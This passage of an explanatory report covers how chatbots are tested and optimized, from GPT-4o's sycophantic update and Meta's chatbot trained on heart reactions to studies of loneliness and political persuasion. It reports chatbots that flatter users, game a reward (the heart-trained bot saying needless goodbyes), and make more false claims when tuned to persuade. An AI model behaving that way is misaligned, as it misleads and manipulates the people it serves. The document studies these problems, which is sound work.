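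The second explanation fits the events better. Testers noticed something wrong before the launch and users complained within two days, so the flattery was visible in single conversations. OpenAI has published no evidence that HH's ratings or return visits later fell, so the episode is not a documented sign reversal like the one in Facebook's notification experiment. The complaints came from the most vocal users, and the average user may have liked HH for as long as it was available.

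The size of the launch probably helped expose the problem. A user in a small test who is told their idea is brilliant has little reason to doubt it. After the full launch, users could compare screenshots and see that the chatbot was praising all of them in the same way.

Randomized experiments show how the same answer can earn a high rating and do some harm. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, 1,605 participants imagined being a person in a dispute whom members of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticized what they had done.

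| Effect of the sycophantic version | Imagined disputes | Own conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being in the right | +43% and +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −21% and −28% | −10% |

Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they were also 13% more inclined to use that chatbot again. A company that chose between versions based on ratings and return visits would have picked the sycophantic one in each of these experiments.

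The results do not show how much of the difference comes from flattery, because the other replies were openly disapproving. Criticism may have lowered people's confidence as much as praise raised it. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as support. In the live chats, nobody had judged who was right in the original conflict, so some people may have had good reason to feel surer of themselves. The experiments also measured people's intentions right after one conversation, not whether they later apologized.

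A longer experiment, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), did include a neutral chatbot. It assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those given a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with the sycophantic version consistently found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them, and over time they increasingly felt that the chatbot understood them. A test based on these ratings would therefore have favoured the sycophantic chatbot on the last day as well as the first. But its users ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale).

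Ibrahim and colleagues let another 500 people try all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. That is well above the third expected by chance, but almost half preferred another style. A company that picks one default by majority vote gives those people the sycophantic style too.

Some harms are too rare for a small A/B test to detect even if the company measures them. In a sample of conversations taken after August 2025, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. In a test with 100,000 people per group, that would be 70 people in each group. If a new version raised the rate by a fifth, its group would have 84 such people, and chance alone produces a gap that large about a quarter of the time. Across ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, the same increase would affect about 112,000 more people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found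 nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. HH was available for only a few days, so most of those cases can't be due to it alone.

### Why the highest-rated version can be a bad one

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law as "a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target." A small mathematical model shows how this can happen even if the original measurement was accurate.

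Suppose a company can build many versions of a chatbot. Each has a quality Q and a level of flattery F, which vary independently across versions and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Users reward both, so a version's rating is P = Q + F. Its lasting value to them is

V = Q − 0.5F².

A little flattery does hardly any harm here, and a lot does a great deal. (A negative F means coldness, which is also harmful in excess.)

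Take all the versions with the same rating, p. Quality and flattery vary equally, so on average each contributes p/2. The average of F² is p²/4 + 1/2, where the extra half comes from differences in flattery among versions with that rating. The expected lasting value is then

E[V | P = p] = p/2 − 0.5 × (p²/4 + 1/2) = p/2 − p²/8 − 1/4.

| Rating | Average quality | Average harm from flattery | Expected lasting value |
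|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 | +0.125 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.25 | −0.25 |
| 6 | 3 | 4.75 | −1.75 |

A company that tests versions rated 0 and 1 will find that the version rated 1 has 0.375 more lasting value. Extending that line to a rating of 6 gives an expected value of 2.0, but the model gives −1.75. The test result was correct, and across randomly chosen versions the correlation between rating and lasting value is 0.58, high enough that most companies would consider the rating an excellent proxy. But the slope of the curve at rating p is 1/2 − p/4, so the benefit of a higher rating shrinks from the start and becomes a loss beyond p = 2.

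How far along the curve a company ends up depends on optimization pressure, meaning how hard it selects or trains for the rating. A version picked at random has an average lasting value of −0.5. Picking the best-rated of 10 raises the average to about +0.16, but it falls to about −0.10 for the best of 100 and to about −0.62 for the best of 1,000, which is worse than picking at random. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model over many thousands of scored answers, so it can optimize for the rating much more strongly than a product team choosing among a handful of finished candidates.

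Unlike the winner's curse, this problem would survive a fresh test, because the winner really does have a high rating.

In this model, changes that look good separately can also do harm together. Suppose each of three changes raises quality by 0.6 and flattery by 1, starting from zero. Each one alone adds 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 to lasting value. Together they change lasting value by 1.8 − 4.5 = −2.7, while the rating rises by 4.8. OpenAI did test its combined update on users, but it measured ratings, preferences and usage, which in this example would have improved.

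This result depends heavily on the assumption that harm grows faster than the rating. If lasting value were Q − 0.5F, its expected value would be p/4, and raising the rating would always help. Both versions of the model give a positive relation between the rating and lasting value near p = 0, so testing small changes there can't show whether strong optimization will be harmful.

Researchers had seen the rise and fall well before the GPT-4o update. In 2020 an OpenAI team trained models to summarize texts using a reward model, a program that learns to predict which summary people will prefer. When the team optimized too hard for the predictions, people liked the summaries less. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in 2022 in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large reward model in place of human judges, trained other reward models on its judgments, and optimized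 for the scores those models gave. The large model's score first rose and then fell. When they selected the best of many answers, the results fitted d(α − βd), the same shape as the curve above, where d measures how far selection has moved the answers from those of the original model. Larger reward models and more training data made the problem less severe.

### Training a chatbot on heart emojis

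Meta has published a test of the same idea on real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the "Love" reaction, a heart that people can attach to a message from Meta's chatbot. About 0.1% of messages get one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would get a heart. Across ten earlier models not trained to earn hearts, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had measured in A/B tests.

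They then trained three chatbots that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three. In a live A/B test, each chatbot answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts received | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | baseline | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

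People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The chatbot trained most strongly on hearts began saying goodbye to people who hadn't finished talking, sometimes in every message. Both heart-trained chatbots asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The biggest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

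A/B tests scored on hearts alone would have ranked the worst-behaved of the three chatbots first. The correlation of 0.95 was good evidence that the reward model could predict hearts, and the prediction held up. But the correlation couldn't show how much hearts would indicate about a chatbot's quality once it had been trained to get them. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. That link also came from ordinary use, before anyone optimized for hearts.

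Tripling the weight on hearts nearly tripled the gain in hearts but quadrupled the loss in helpfulness. The model predicts this pattern when harm grows faster than the rating, but two trained chatbots are too few to establish a curve. The helpfulness score is also a proxy, because it came from another reward model. The margin of error for the smaller gain in hearts runs from just under 1% to 19% if every prompt is treated as independent, and it is probably wider because one person can send many prompts.

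### Did users' ratings cause the flattery?

Two studies from late 2026 suggest that chatbots flatter people only partly because people reward flattery. That reward is the common explanation, and OpenAI's account is consistent with it. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three models whose developers had published every stage. They tested each model on three benchmarks, for nine comparisons in all. Training on human or automated preferences raised sycophancy in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The models' sycophancy scores before that stage were already at least 92% as high as after it, so most of the flattery came from the original training text and the example answers.

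Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined user preferences directly. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, visitors preferred the more agreeable answer in 28.4% of votes and the less agreeable one in 19.8%. The rest were ties. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user's claim was true and agreeing was the right response. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap grew to 23 points. In a dataset built to represent people from five countries, people preferred the less agreeable answer to such claims slightly more often. The responses people reward therefore depend on who they are and what researchers ask them to judge.

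These findings make it less likely that ratings are the main source of sycophancy in general. They don't rule out the ratings as the cause in OpenAI's case, because GPT-4o had already been through all the usual training stages when the update added a new reward. Even a weak preference for sycophancy can cause problems if training optimizes for it strongly. The March version of GPT-4o was already too sycophantic, which is consistent with the update amplifying an existing tendency.

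Developers can produce the same effect without user ratings. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training models for warmth raised their rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points, and by 11.0 points when users included a belief in their question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that giving a model a profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models. OpenAI had noticed that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general increase. If memory contributes, a short test could miss part of the problem because the chatbot would have had less time to learn about each user.

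### Would a sycophancy test have been enough?

A less worrying interpretation of the episode is that OpenAI only lacked one measurement. Its competitor Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. A few hundred prompts containing bad ideas would probably have revealed HH's sycophancy in an afternoon, without a long experiment or a theory of over-optimization. The AI newsletter Interconnects describes HH as a "slightly borked model" and points out that odd behaviour is common during development and hard to pin down, so overruling good test results because of a feeling is risky. A sycophancy score would have given the testers quantitative evidence for their concern.

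OpenAI's changes largely followed this reading. The company added sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early. For GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the score on a fixed set of prompts fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the version that reasons before answering. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

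That is a large improvement, and it came within four months of the rollback. The A/B figures are stronger evidence because they come from real conversations. The fixed-prompt score is harder to interpret because OpenAI had trained the model to do well on that kind of score. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the obvious flattery was worth removing but worries that training against what a test can detect will leave flattery that people don't notice.

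The earlier model can represent this worry if we split flattery into an obvious half, which the company measures and stops rewarding, and a subtle half that it can't measure, each with a variance of 1/2. The company now optimizes s, which is quality plus subtle flattery, and the expected lasting value becomes 2s/3 − s²/18 − 5/12. The peak moves from a score of 2 to a score of 6, where lasting value is about +1.6, compared with −1.75 at the same score under the old target. So even a partial measure is very useful, because the company can optimize much harder before it does harm. But past the new peak, lasting value falls again, and the company's tests don't pick up the flattery that remains.

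A company also has to guess what to measure. Flattery was an obvious candidate by 2025, but hardly anyone would have thought to test whether a chatbot says goodbye too often. Meta's researchers found that fault by reading conversations, much as OpenAI's testers had sensed a problem by talking to HH. The missing-metric explanation is convincing for OpenAI's flaw but weaker as a general defence, because each new reward can produce a fault that nobody has yet identified.

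OpenAI also still has reasons to want users to like ChatGPT. Three days before releasing GPT-5, it wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it doesn't judge success by time spent but does look at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. According to the *Times*, HH had done well on daily returns. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI made it warmer. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on the company's developer forum, quotes OpenAI's assurance that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy". In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

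The same month, OpenAI released an update to GPT-5 for conversations with people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the update made responses that fell short of the company's standards 65% to 80% less frequent. It also describes new evaluations, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot. Flattery has remained a problem for later versions. In October 2026, the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus reported in *Egy korszak véget ér* that OpenAI was putting more emphasis on having ChatGPT contradict users when they are wrong.

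## Chatbots and loneliness, from single sessions to a year of use

Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within two days of its release, but if a chatbot makes people lonelier or more dependent on it, the change may take months, and no single conversation would reveal it. Researchers have studied these outcomes over periods from 15 minutes to a year. The shortest studies report that chatbots relieve loneliness, most trials lasting several weeks find little effect either way, and a year-long study links more chatbot use to more loneliness. An early benefit may turn into a later harm, but the pattern could also reflect differences in what the studies compared, whom they recruited and when they asked people how lonely they felt.

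### Relief after 15 minutes

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) asked people to spend 15 minutes with a chatbot, with another person, on YouTube or doing nothing. Participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

| Activity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Another person | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
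| Nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The small drop after YouTube was not statistically significant. The chatbot did about as well as the other person, but with groups of 54 and 46 people, the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference.

In a later experiment with 1,381 people, three versions of a chatbot ran on the same OpenAI model, GPT-4, and the result depended heavily on their instructions. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points after a chat with a caring companion and by 2.1 after a chat with a formal, unemotional assistant. It did not fall after a chat with a version that would help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. De Freitas and colleagues attribute most of the companion's advantage to people feeling heard.

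In a one-week experiment, 314 people talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes every day, while 362 people in a control group only answered the loneliness questions. The chatbot users' loneliness scores averaged 36.6 points before a chat and 30.7 after it. The drop was largest on the first day and stayed about the same size on the other six.

The control group also became less lonely during the week, perhaps because the daily questions felt like a form of attention. Its average for the week works out to about 36 points, close to the 36.6 that the companion's users reported before each chat. So by the next day's chat, users were about as lonely as people without a chatbot. The experiment shows that a chat brings relief every day for a week, but not that the relief lasts until the next day.

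### Two weeks with a chatbot, a stranger or a journal

A trial led by the University of British Columbia was better suited to detecting a lasting change. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, studied 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, some students texted every day with Sam, a chatbot designed to act like a caring friend. Others texted with a randomly chosen first-year student, and the rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal. The students completed a standard loneliness questionnaire before the trial and on day 15.

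Students who texted another student became about 9% less lonely, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with Sam, the chatbot, reduced loneliness no more than writing in the journal did. But UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling. Similarly, people in the one-week experiment felt better straight after a chat, but by the next day they were about as lonely as people without a chatbot.

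*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a 2026 review, questions whether the comparison with human partners was fair, because the paired students had met briefly face to face before they began texting and it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. A fellow student can also become a real friend, and the students with human partners were the most likely to keep texting after the trial. These objections don't affect the comparison between Sam and the journal. But with about 100 students in each group, the trial would often miss a benefit of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the relief after each chat in the one-week experiment.

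Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to return empathy to a person. The researchers suggest that being able to care for someone else helps people feel less lonely. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, cautions that students have many opportunities to meet people, so a chatbot might help an isolated person more, such as an elderly person living alone.

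### Four weeks of different chatbots

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of 981 people by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and varied whether the conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. According to the updated report, none of these differences significantly affected loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one makes a difference.

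Participants could use the chatbot as much as they liked, and those who used it more had consistently worse outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, but people who were already struggling may also have used the chatbot more. Suppose everyone starts the month with a loneliness score of 30. Half of the participants then have a bad month, because of a breakup for example. They end it at 50 and talk to the chatbot for 30 minutes a day. The others stay at 30 and talk to it for ten minutes. The heavy users end up 20 points lonelier even if the chatbot has no effect at all, and adjusting for their loneliness at the start wouldn't remove the difference. (These numbers are invented.)

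*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger four-week trial that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran with the University of Oxford. The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults, who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity, to make Meta's Llama 3.1 warmer or colder in small steps. The warmer versions joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to build a relationship with the user.

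After the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the lead had shrunk to four points, because people tired of the warm versions and came to like the cold ones more than they had at first. If both trends continued linearly, the lead would disappear after about 11 more sessions, but they might equally level off. A company that chose a chatbot's personality from single conversations would overestimate how much users will value warmth a month later.

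People with warm versions were also sadder when the week's conversations ended, by an average of six points. This sadness increased over the month in every group, and somewhat faster with the warm versions. But most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot altogether, so it may reflect the approaching end of the study more than steadily growing attachment.

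Kirk and colleagues describe a gap between wanting and liking, in which people want to continue an activity they enjoy less and less. They found signs of this in 23% of participants. That figure is hard to interpret, because if wanting and liking each rose or fell at random, independently of each other, about a quarter of people would still show the pattern. The difference between the randomized groups is better evidence. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who got a warm version of the chatbot instead of a cold one.

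None of this improved or worsened mental health. The warm and cold versions had the same effect on emotional health, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations. Social health, which combines loneliness and contact with other people, was 0.04 standard deviations better with the warm versions, but the data are also consistent with no difference.

The topic did have a small effect. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned half of the participants to talk about personal and emotional matters and half to debate British policy. After a month, the first group's emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations worse than the second's. To find out whether emotional conversations did harm or political ones did good, the researchers compared both groups with 1,506 people who had talked to the chatbot only once. The emotional group was doing about as well as these people, and the policy group was doing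 better. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to one session or a month of sessions, so the people in the two studies may have differed from the start.

### Five weeks of assigned use and a survey a year later

Chandra and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, told 89 people to use an AI system for social and emotional purposes, such as talking through personal struggles, for at least ten minutes a day. Each used one of four products, including ChatGPT Plus and Google's Gemini Advanced. Another 60 people used AI and the internet as usual. Over five weeks in the summer of 2024, the first group grew more attached to the AI and found it more empathetic, but neither group reported a measurable increase in dependence. With so few people, a simple comparison of the two groups at the end could reliably detect only differences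 of about half a standard deviation or more.

A year later, 114 of the participants answered another survey. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) studied which of them had developed problematic use, meaning use that is hard to control and interferes with the rest of a person's life. People who reported stronger motives for using AI at the end of the 2024 trial had more problematic use in 2025, whether the motive was to escape stress, have company, be entertained or get things done. The link was explained mainly by people using AI to manage their feelings, and less by how often they used it.

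The follow-up can't show that problematic use increased during the year, because the researchers measured it only at the end. They asked what people used AI for in the same survey, so the results don't establish whether those uses came before the problematic use. The questions also overlap somewhat, because the scale that Suh and colleagues adapted counts turning to ChatGPT to relieve anxiety or helplessness as a sign of problematic use. People who use AI to manage their feelings will therefore tend to score higher almost by definition.

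A tool built to improve wellbeing had a more favourable result. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomized trial at several institutions in which loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, but faster in the group with the tool. The trial found no difference between the groups in how negative emotions such as anxiety and anger changed. So a chatbot can reduce loneliness beyond a single session, at least if its developers design it for that purpose.

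### Following more than 2,000 adults for a year

Folk and Dunn, who both worked on the student trial, also followed ordinary users for much longer. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), they surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. They examined whether a change in a person's use of chatbots for company predicted a later change in loneliness, and vice versa. They didn't assign anyone to use a chatbot.

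The result depended on how Folk and Dunn measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, increased chatbot use predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected. They call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

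Surveying the same people repeatedly clearly improves on a single survey because it shows the order of events, but it can't rule out other causes that affect both chatbot use and loneliness. Someone whose marriage is slowly failing may start talking to a chatbot in March and feel isolated by July, whether or not the chatbot contributes. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, make the general point that when a user becomes more isolated, AI use may be a cause, a response, or both.

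Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (2026) describes a quasi-experimental study of social media posts that raises the same concern. The researchers looked for suitable comparisons among people who had chosen for themselves whether to use an AI companion. The well-being of those who chose one may already have been changing differently from that of those who didn't.

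### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, assigned at random. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. The participants were not typical companion users, since 84% said they used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection.

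During the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. That difference would move someone from the median to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. People in the 14-day group also met more people in person and felt better supported. The gap between the groups in daily social contact widened over time. Emotional state, general wellbeing and time spent working did not change significantly.

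Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI replaces small exchanges with other people, even when people don't use it for company. About 8% of the 14-day group said they had turned to people for help or conversation they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. But 42% noticed little or no change in their social lives.

The loneliness result is only just statistically significant, and dropout was uneven. In the 14-day group, which could earn $80 by staying off AI, 86% completed the last survey of the two weeks, compared with 74% in the one-day group, which could earn $5.71. If more of the one-day group had stayed, the difference might have been smaller. But dropout alone could explain the whole effect only if the extra people who left had improved by about 0.7 standard deviations more than those who stayed, which is a lot. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates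 when they reweighted the data to account for dropout.

Participants also knew which group they were in and answered repeated questions about their social lives, which may have encouraged some to see friends or to report they had. All had been willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so people who depend on it heavily are probably missing from the sample.

Two weeks after the trial, the 14-day group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. The margins of error are too wide to tell whether the effect had grown. The 14-day group also reported using AI less than the one-day group did, but the usage records that some participants shared show no significant difference between the groups.

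### Why the results don't simply conflict

The trials answer different questions, because each one changed something different and compared it with something different.

| Trial | Treated group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, one week | Talked to a companion chatbot | Answered a short daily survey |
| Li and colleagues, two weeks | Texted a caring chatbot | Wrote a sentence a day, or texted a student |
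| Fang and colleagues, four weeks | Used voice, or talked about personal matters | Used text, or talked about other things |
| Kirk and colleagues, four weeks | Talked to a warm chatbot | Talked to a cold chatbot |
| Chandra and colleagues, five weeks | Used AI for emotional support | Used AI as usual |
| Zhao and colleagues, two weeks | Gave up AI for 14 days | Gave up AI for one day |

A chatbot can do better than a survey form and still do worse than another student. The null results from the two four-week trials mean that different kinds of chatbot had similar effects on loneliness, but all of them could have made people lonelier, or less lonely, by the same amount. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) gave their control group text-based word games, which helps separate the effect of companionship from that of time spent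 typing on a screen.

The trials also assigned modest amounts of use, typically five to 15 minutes a day, far less than the three hours a night that a heavy user might spend talking to a companion. The surveys and the voluntary-use results include heavier users, but those people chose to use chatbots heavily, and whatever led them to do so may also affect how lonely they are. The randomized trials are therefore most reliable for light use, although most public concern is about heavy use.

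Giving up AI is not the reverse of starting to use it, just as switching off X's ranked feed did not undo the effect of switching it on. Zhao and colleagues' participants had used ChatGPT for at least a month, and many for much longer. Someone who has lost touch with a colleague after two years of asking ChatGPT instead may not repair the friendship in two weeks, in which case the trial understates the effect of long use. But a short break can also prompt people to see friends more often than they would keep up for a year. The participants also gave up a tool that answered their questions, whereas people in the companion trials gained something to talk to.

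Finally, the studies involved different chatbots. De Freitas and colleagues used a version of GPT-3 in 2023 and GPT-4 in 2024. Kirk and colleagues used Llama 3.1 in 2025, and Zhao and colleagues' participants stopped using the AI systems of mid-2026. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found relationship-seeking behaviour had increased by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. De Freitas and colleagues got very different results from a single model just by changing its instructions, so differences between models could easily account for some of the differences between the studies' results.

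### What duration can and can't explain

The clearest evidence of change over time comes from within single trials. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warm chatbots lost most of their lead while the model and the participants stayed the same. The topic of conversation showed an effect on emotional health a month later in participants who talked every weekday, but not in those who had only one session. Longer exposure could reasonably explain both findings, although the comparison between one session and a month was not randomized.

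Duration can't explain why the one-week experiment found relief and the student trial did not. Participants in the first reported how they felt right after a chat, while those in the second reported at the end of the two weeks. Running the one-week experiment for a year would probably not have changed its conclusion if participants had still reported right after each chat. Fang and colleagues found no effect from assigned conditions but a link with heavy use, in the same people over the same four weeks, so duration can't explain that difference either. Nor can it explain any difference between the student trial and the trial of giving up AI, which both lasted two weeks.

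Slow harm could still account for some of the difference between the trials and the 12-month study. Zhao and colleagues found that people with older ChatGPT accounts became less lonely when they stopped, while daily time on AI made no difference. This is what one would expect if the effects of AI build up over years. However, people who signed up early probably differ from later users in other ways, such as their jobs.

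A four-week trial could easily miss an effect that builds up slowly. If a warm chatbot made people lonelier than a cold one by 0.2 standard deviations over a year, at a steady rate, the difference after four weeks would be about 0.015 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues' margin of error for social health was four times that, and they would have needed roughly 30 times as many participants to detect the difference reliably. A year-long trial with the same 2,000 people could detect the full difference if most of them stayed to the end.

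## Political persuasion by chatbots, from survey experiments to elections

Researchers can easily detect a chatbot's effect on political opinions after one conversation of less than ten minutes, at least when they have told the chatbot to persuade. Estimating how much of that effect would carry over to an election is much harder, because most voters will never talk to a campaign's chatbot and those who do will also hear from the other side.

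### Two large experiments from 2025

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models for an average of nine minutes, and rated the statement again. The models had instructions to argue for a particular side of one of 707 issues. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

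In the first experiment, a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved the average rating by about 9 points, while a 200-word message written by the same model moved it by 6. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved it by almost 12 points.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues published a study in *Nature* on the same day in December 2025, about candidates instead of issues. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe its American experiment, which had more than 2,000 participants. About six minutes with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the shifts among opposition supporters reached 10 points, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. About one person in 25 in the United States, and one in 10 in the other two countries, said they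 had changed how they intended to vote. A possible explanation for the smaller American effect is that most Americans already had firm opinions of Trump.

### Training a chatbot to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues also optimized chatbots for persuasion, a step that most user studies leave out. They used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicts how much a reply will change a person's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most.

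Using a reward model to choose replies raised the effect of two of Meta's open Llama models on new participants by 2.3 points, from a baseline of 7.3. The smaller model became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a group with little computing power could use the method. With commercial models, the average gain was only 0.6 points, from a baseline of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies may be more alike, so the reward model has less variety to choose from.

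Hackenburg and colleagues measured the gain on new people, so the winner's curse can't explain it. Optimization also hadn't reached the point, described in the GPT-4o section, where a higher score goes with a worse outcome. But choosing the best of about 12 replies is mild optimization, and a campaign could optimize much more strongly.

Optimizing the Llama models for persuasion also had an unintended side effect, lowering the proportion of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Meta's chatbot had similarly begun saying needless goodbyes when it was trained to get heart reactions. The most persuasive replies contained many factual claims, and chatbots that made more claims tended to get more of them wrong. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

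They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions, training and personal data would move opinions by 15.9 points, with 30% of its claims inaccurate. The average across all the conditions they tested was 9.4 points, with 16% of claims inaccurate.

The false claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims, not the reason people changed their minds. A Llama model told to make things up made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In Lin and colleagues' study, the chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, Nature Asia reports, although all the chatbots were told to be truthful.

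The reward model predicted opinions during the conversation rather than on election day. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants a month later only in the first experiment, before they had trained any model to persuade. The extra 2.3 points may therefore fade faster or more slowly than the rest of the effect.

A method that works in one experiment may also fail in another. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested the fact-and-evidence instructions that had worked best in the British study on four models in the United States and found no overall benefit. With GPT-4.1, the instructions reduced the share of people the chatbot persuaded by about a quarter, from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points.

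### What remains after one month and after ten

In the British study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In Lin and colleagues' American experiment, about a third of the effect remained.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer in a later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which compared AI models with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and four world champion debaters. In September 2026 they surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, most of them about ten months after the conversation. The AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero.

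AI led by more than five points in the immediate comparison and by 1.5 points ten months later. The early result was right about which side was ahead, but it would have been a poor guide to the size of a lasting advantage. Because some of the effect lasted, participants were probably not just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

### From opinions to actions

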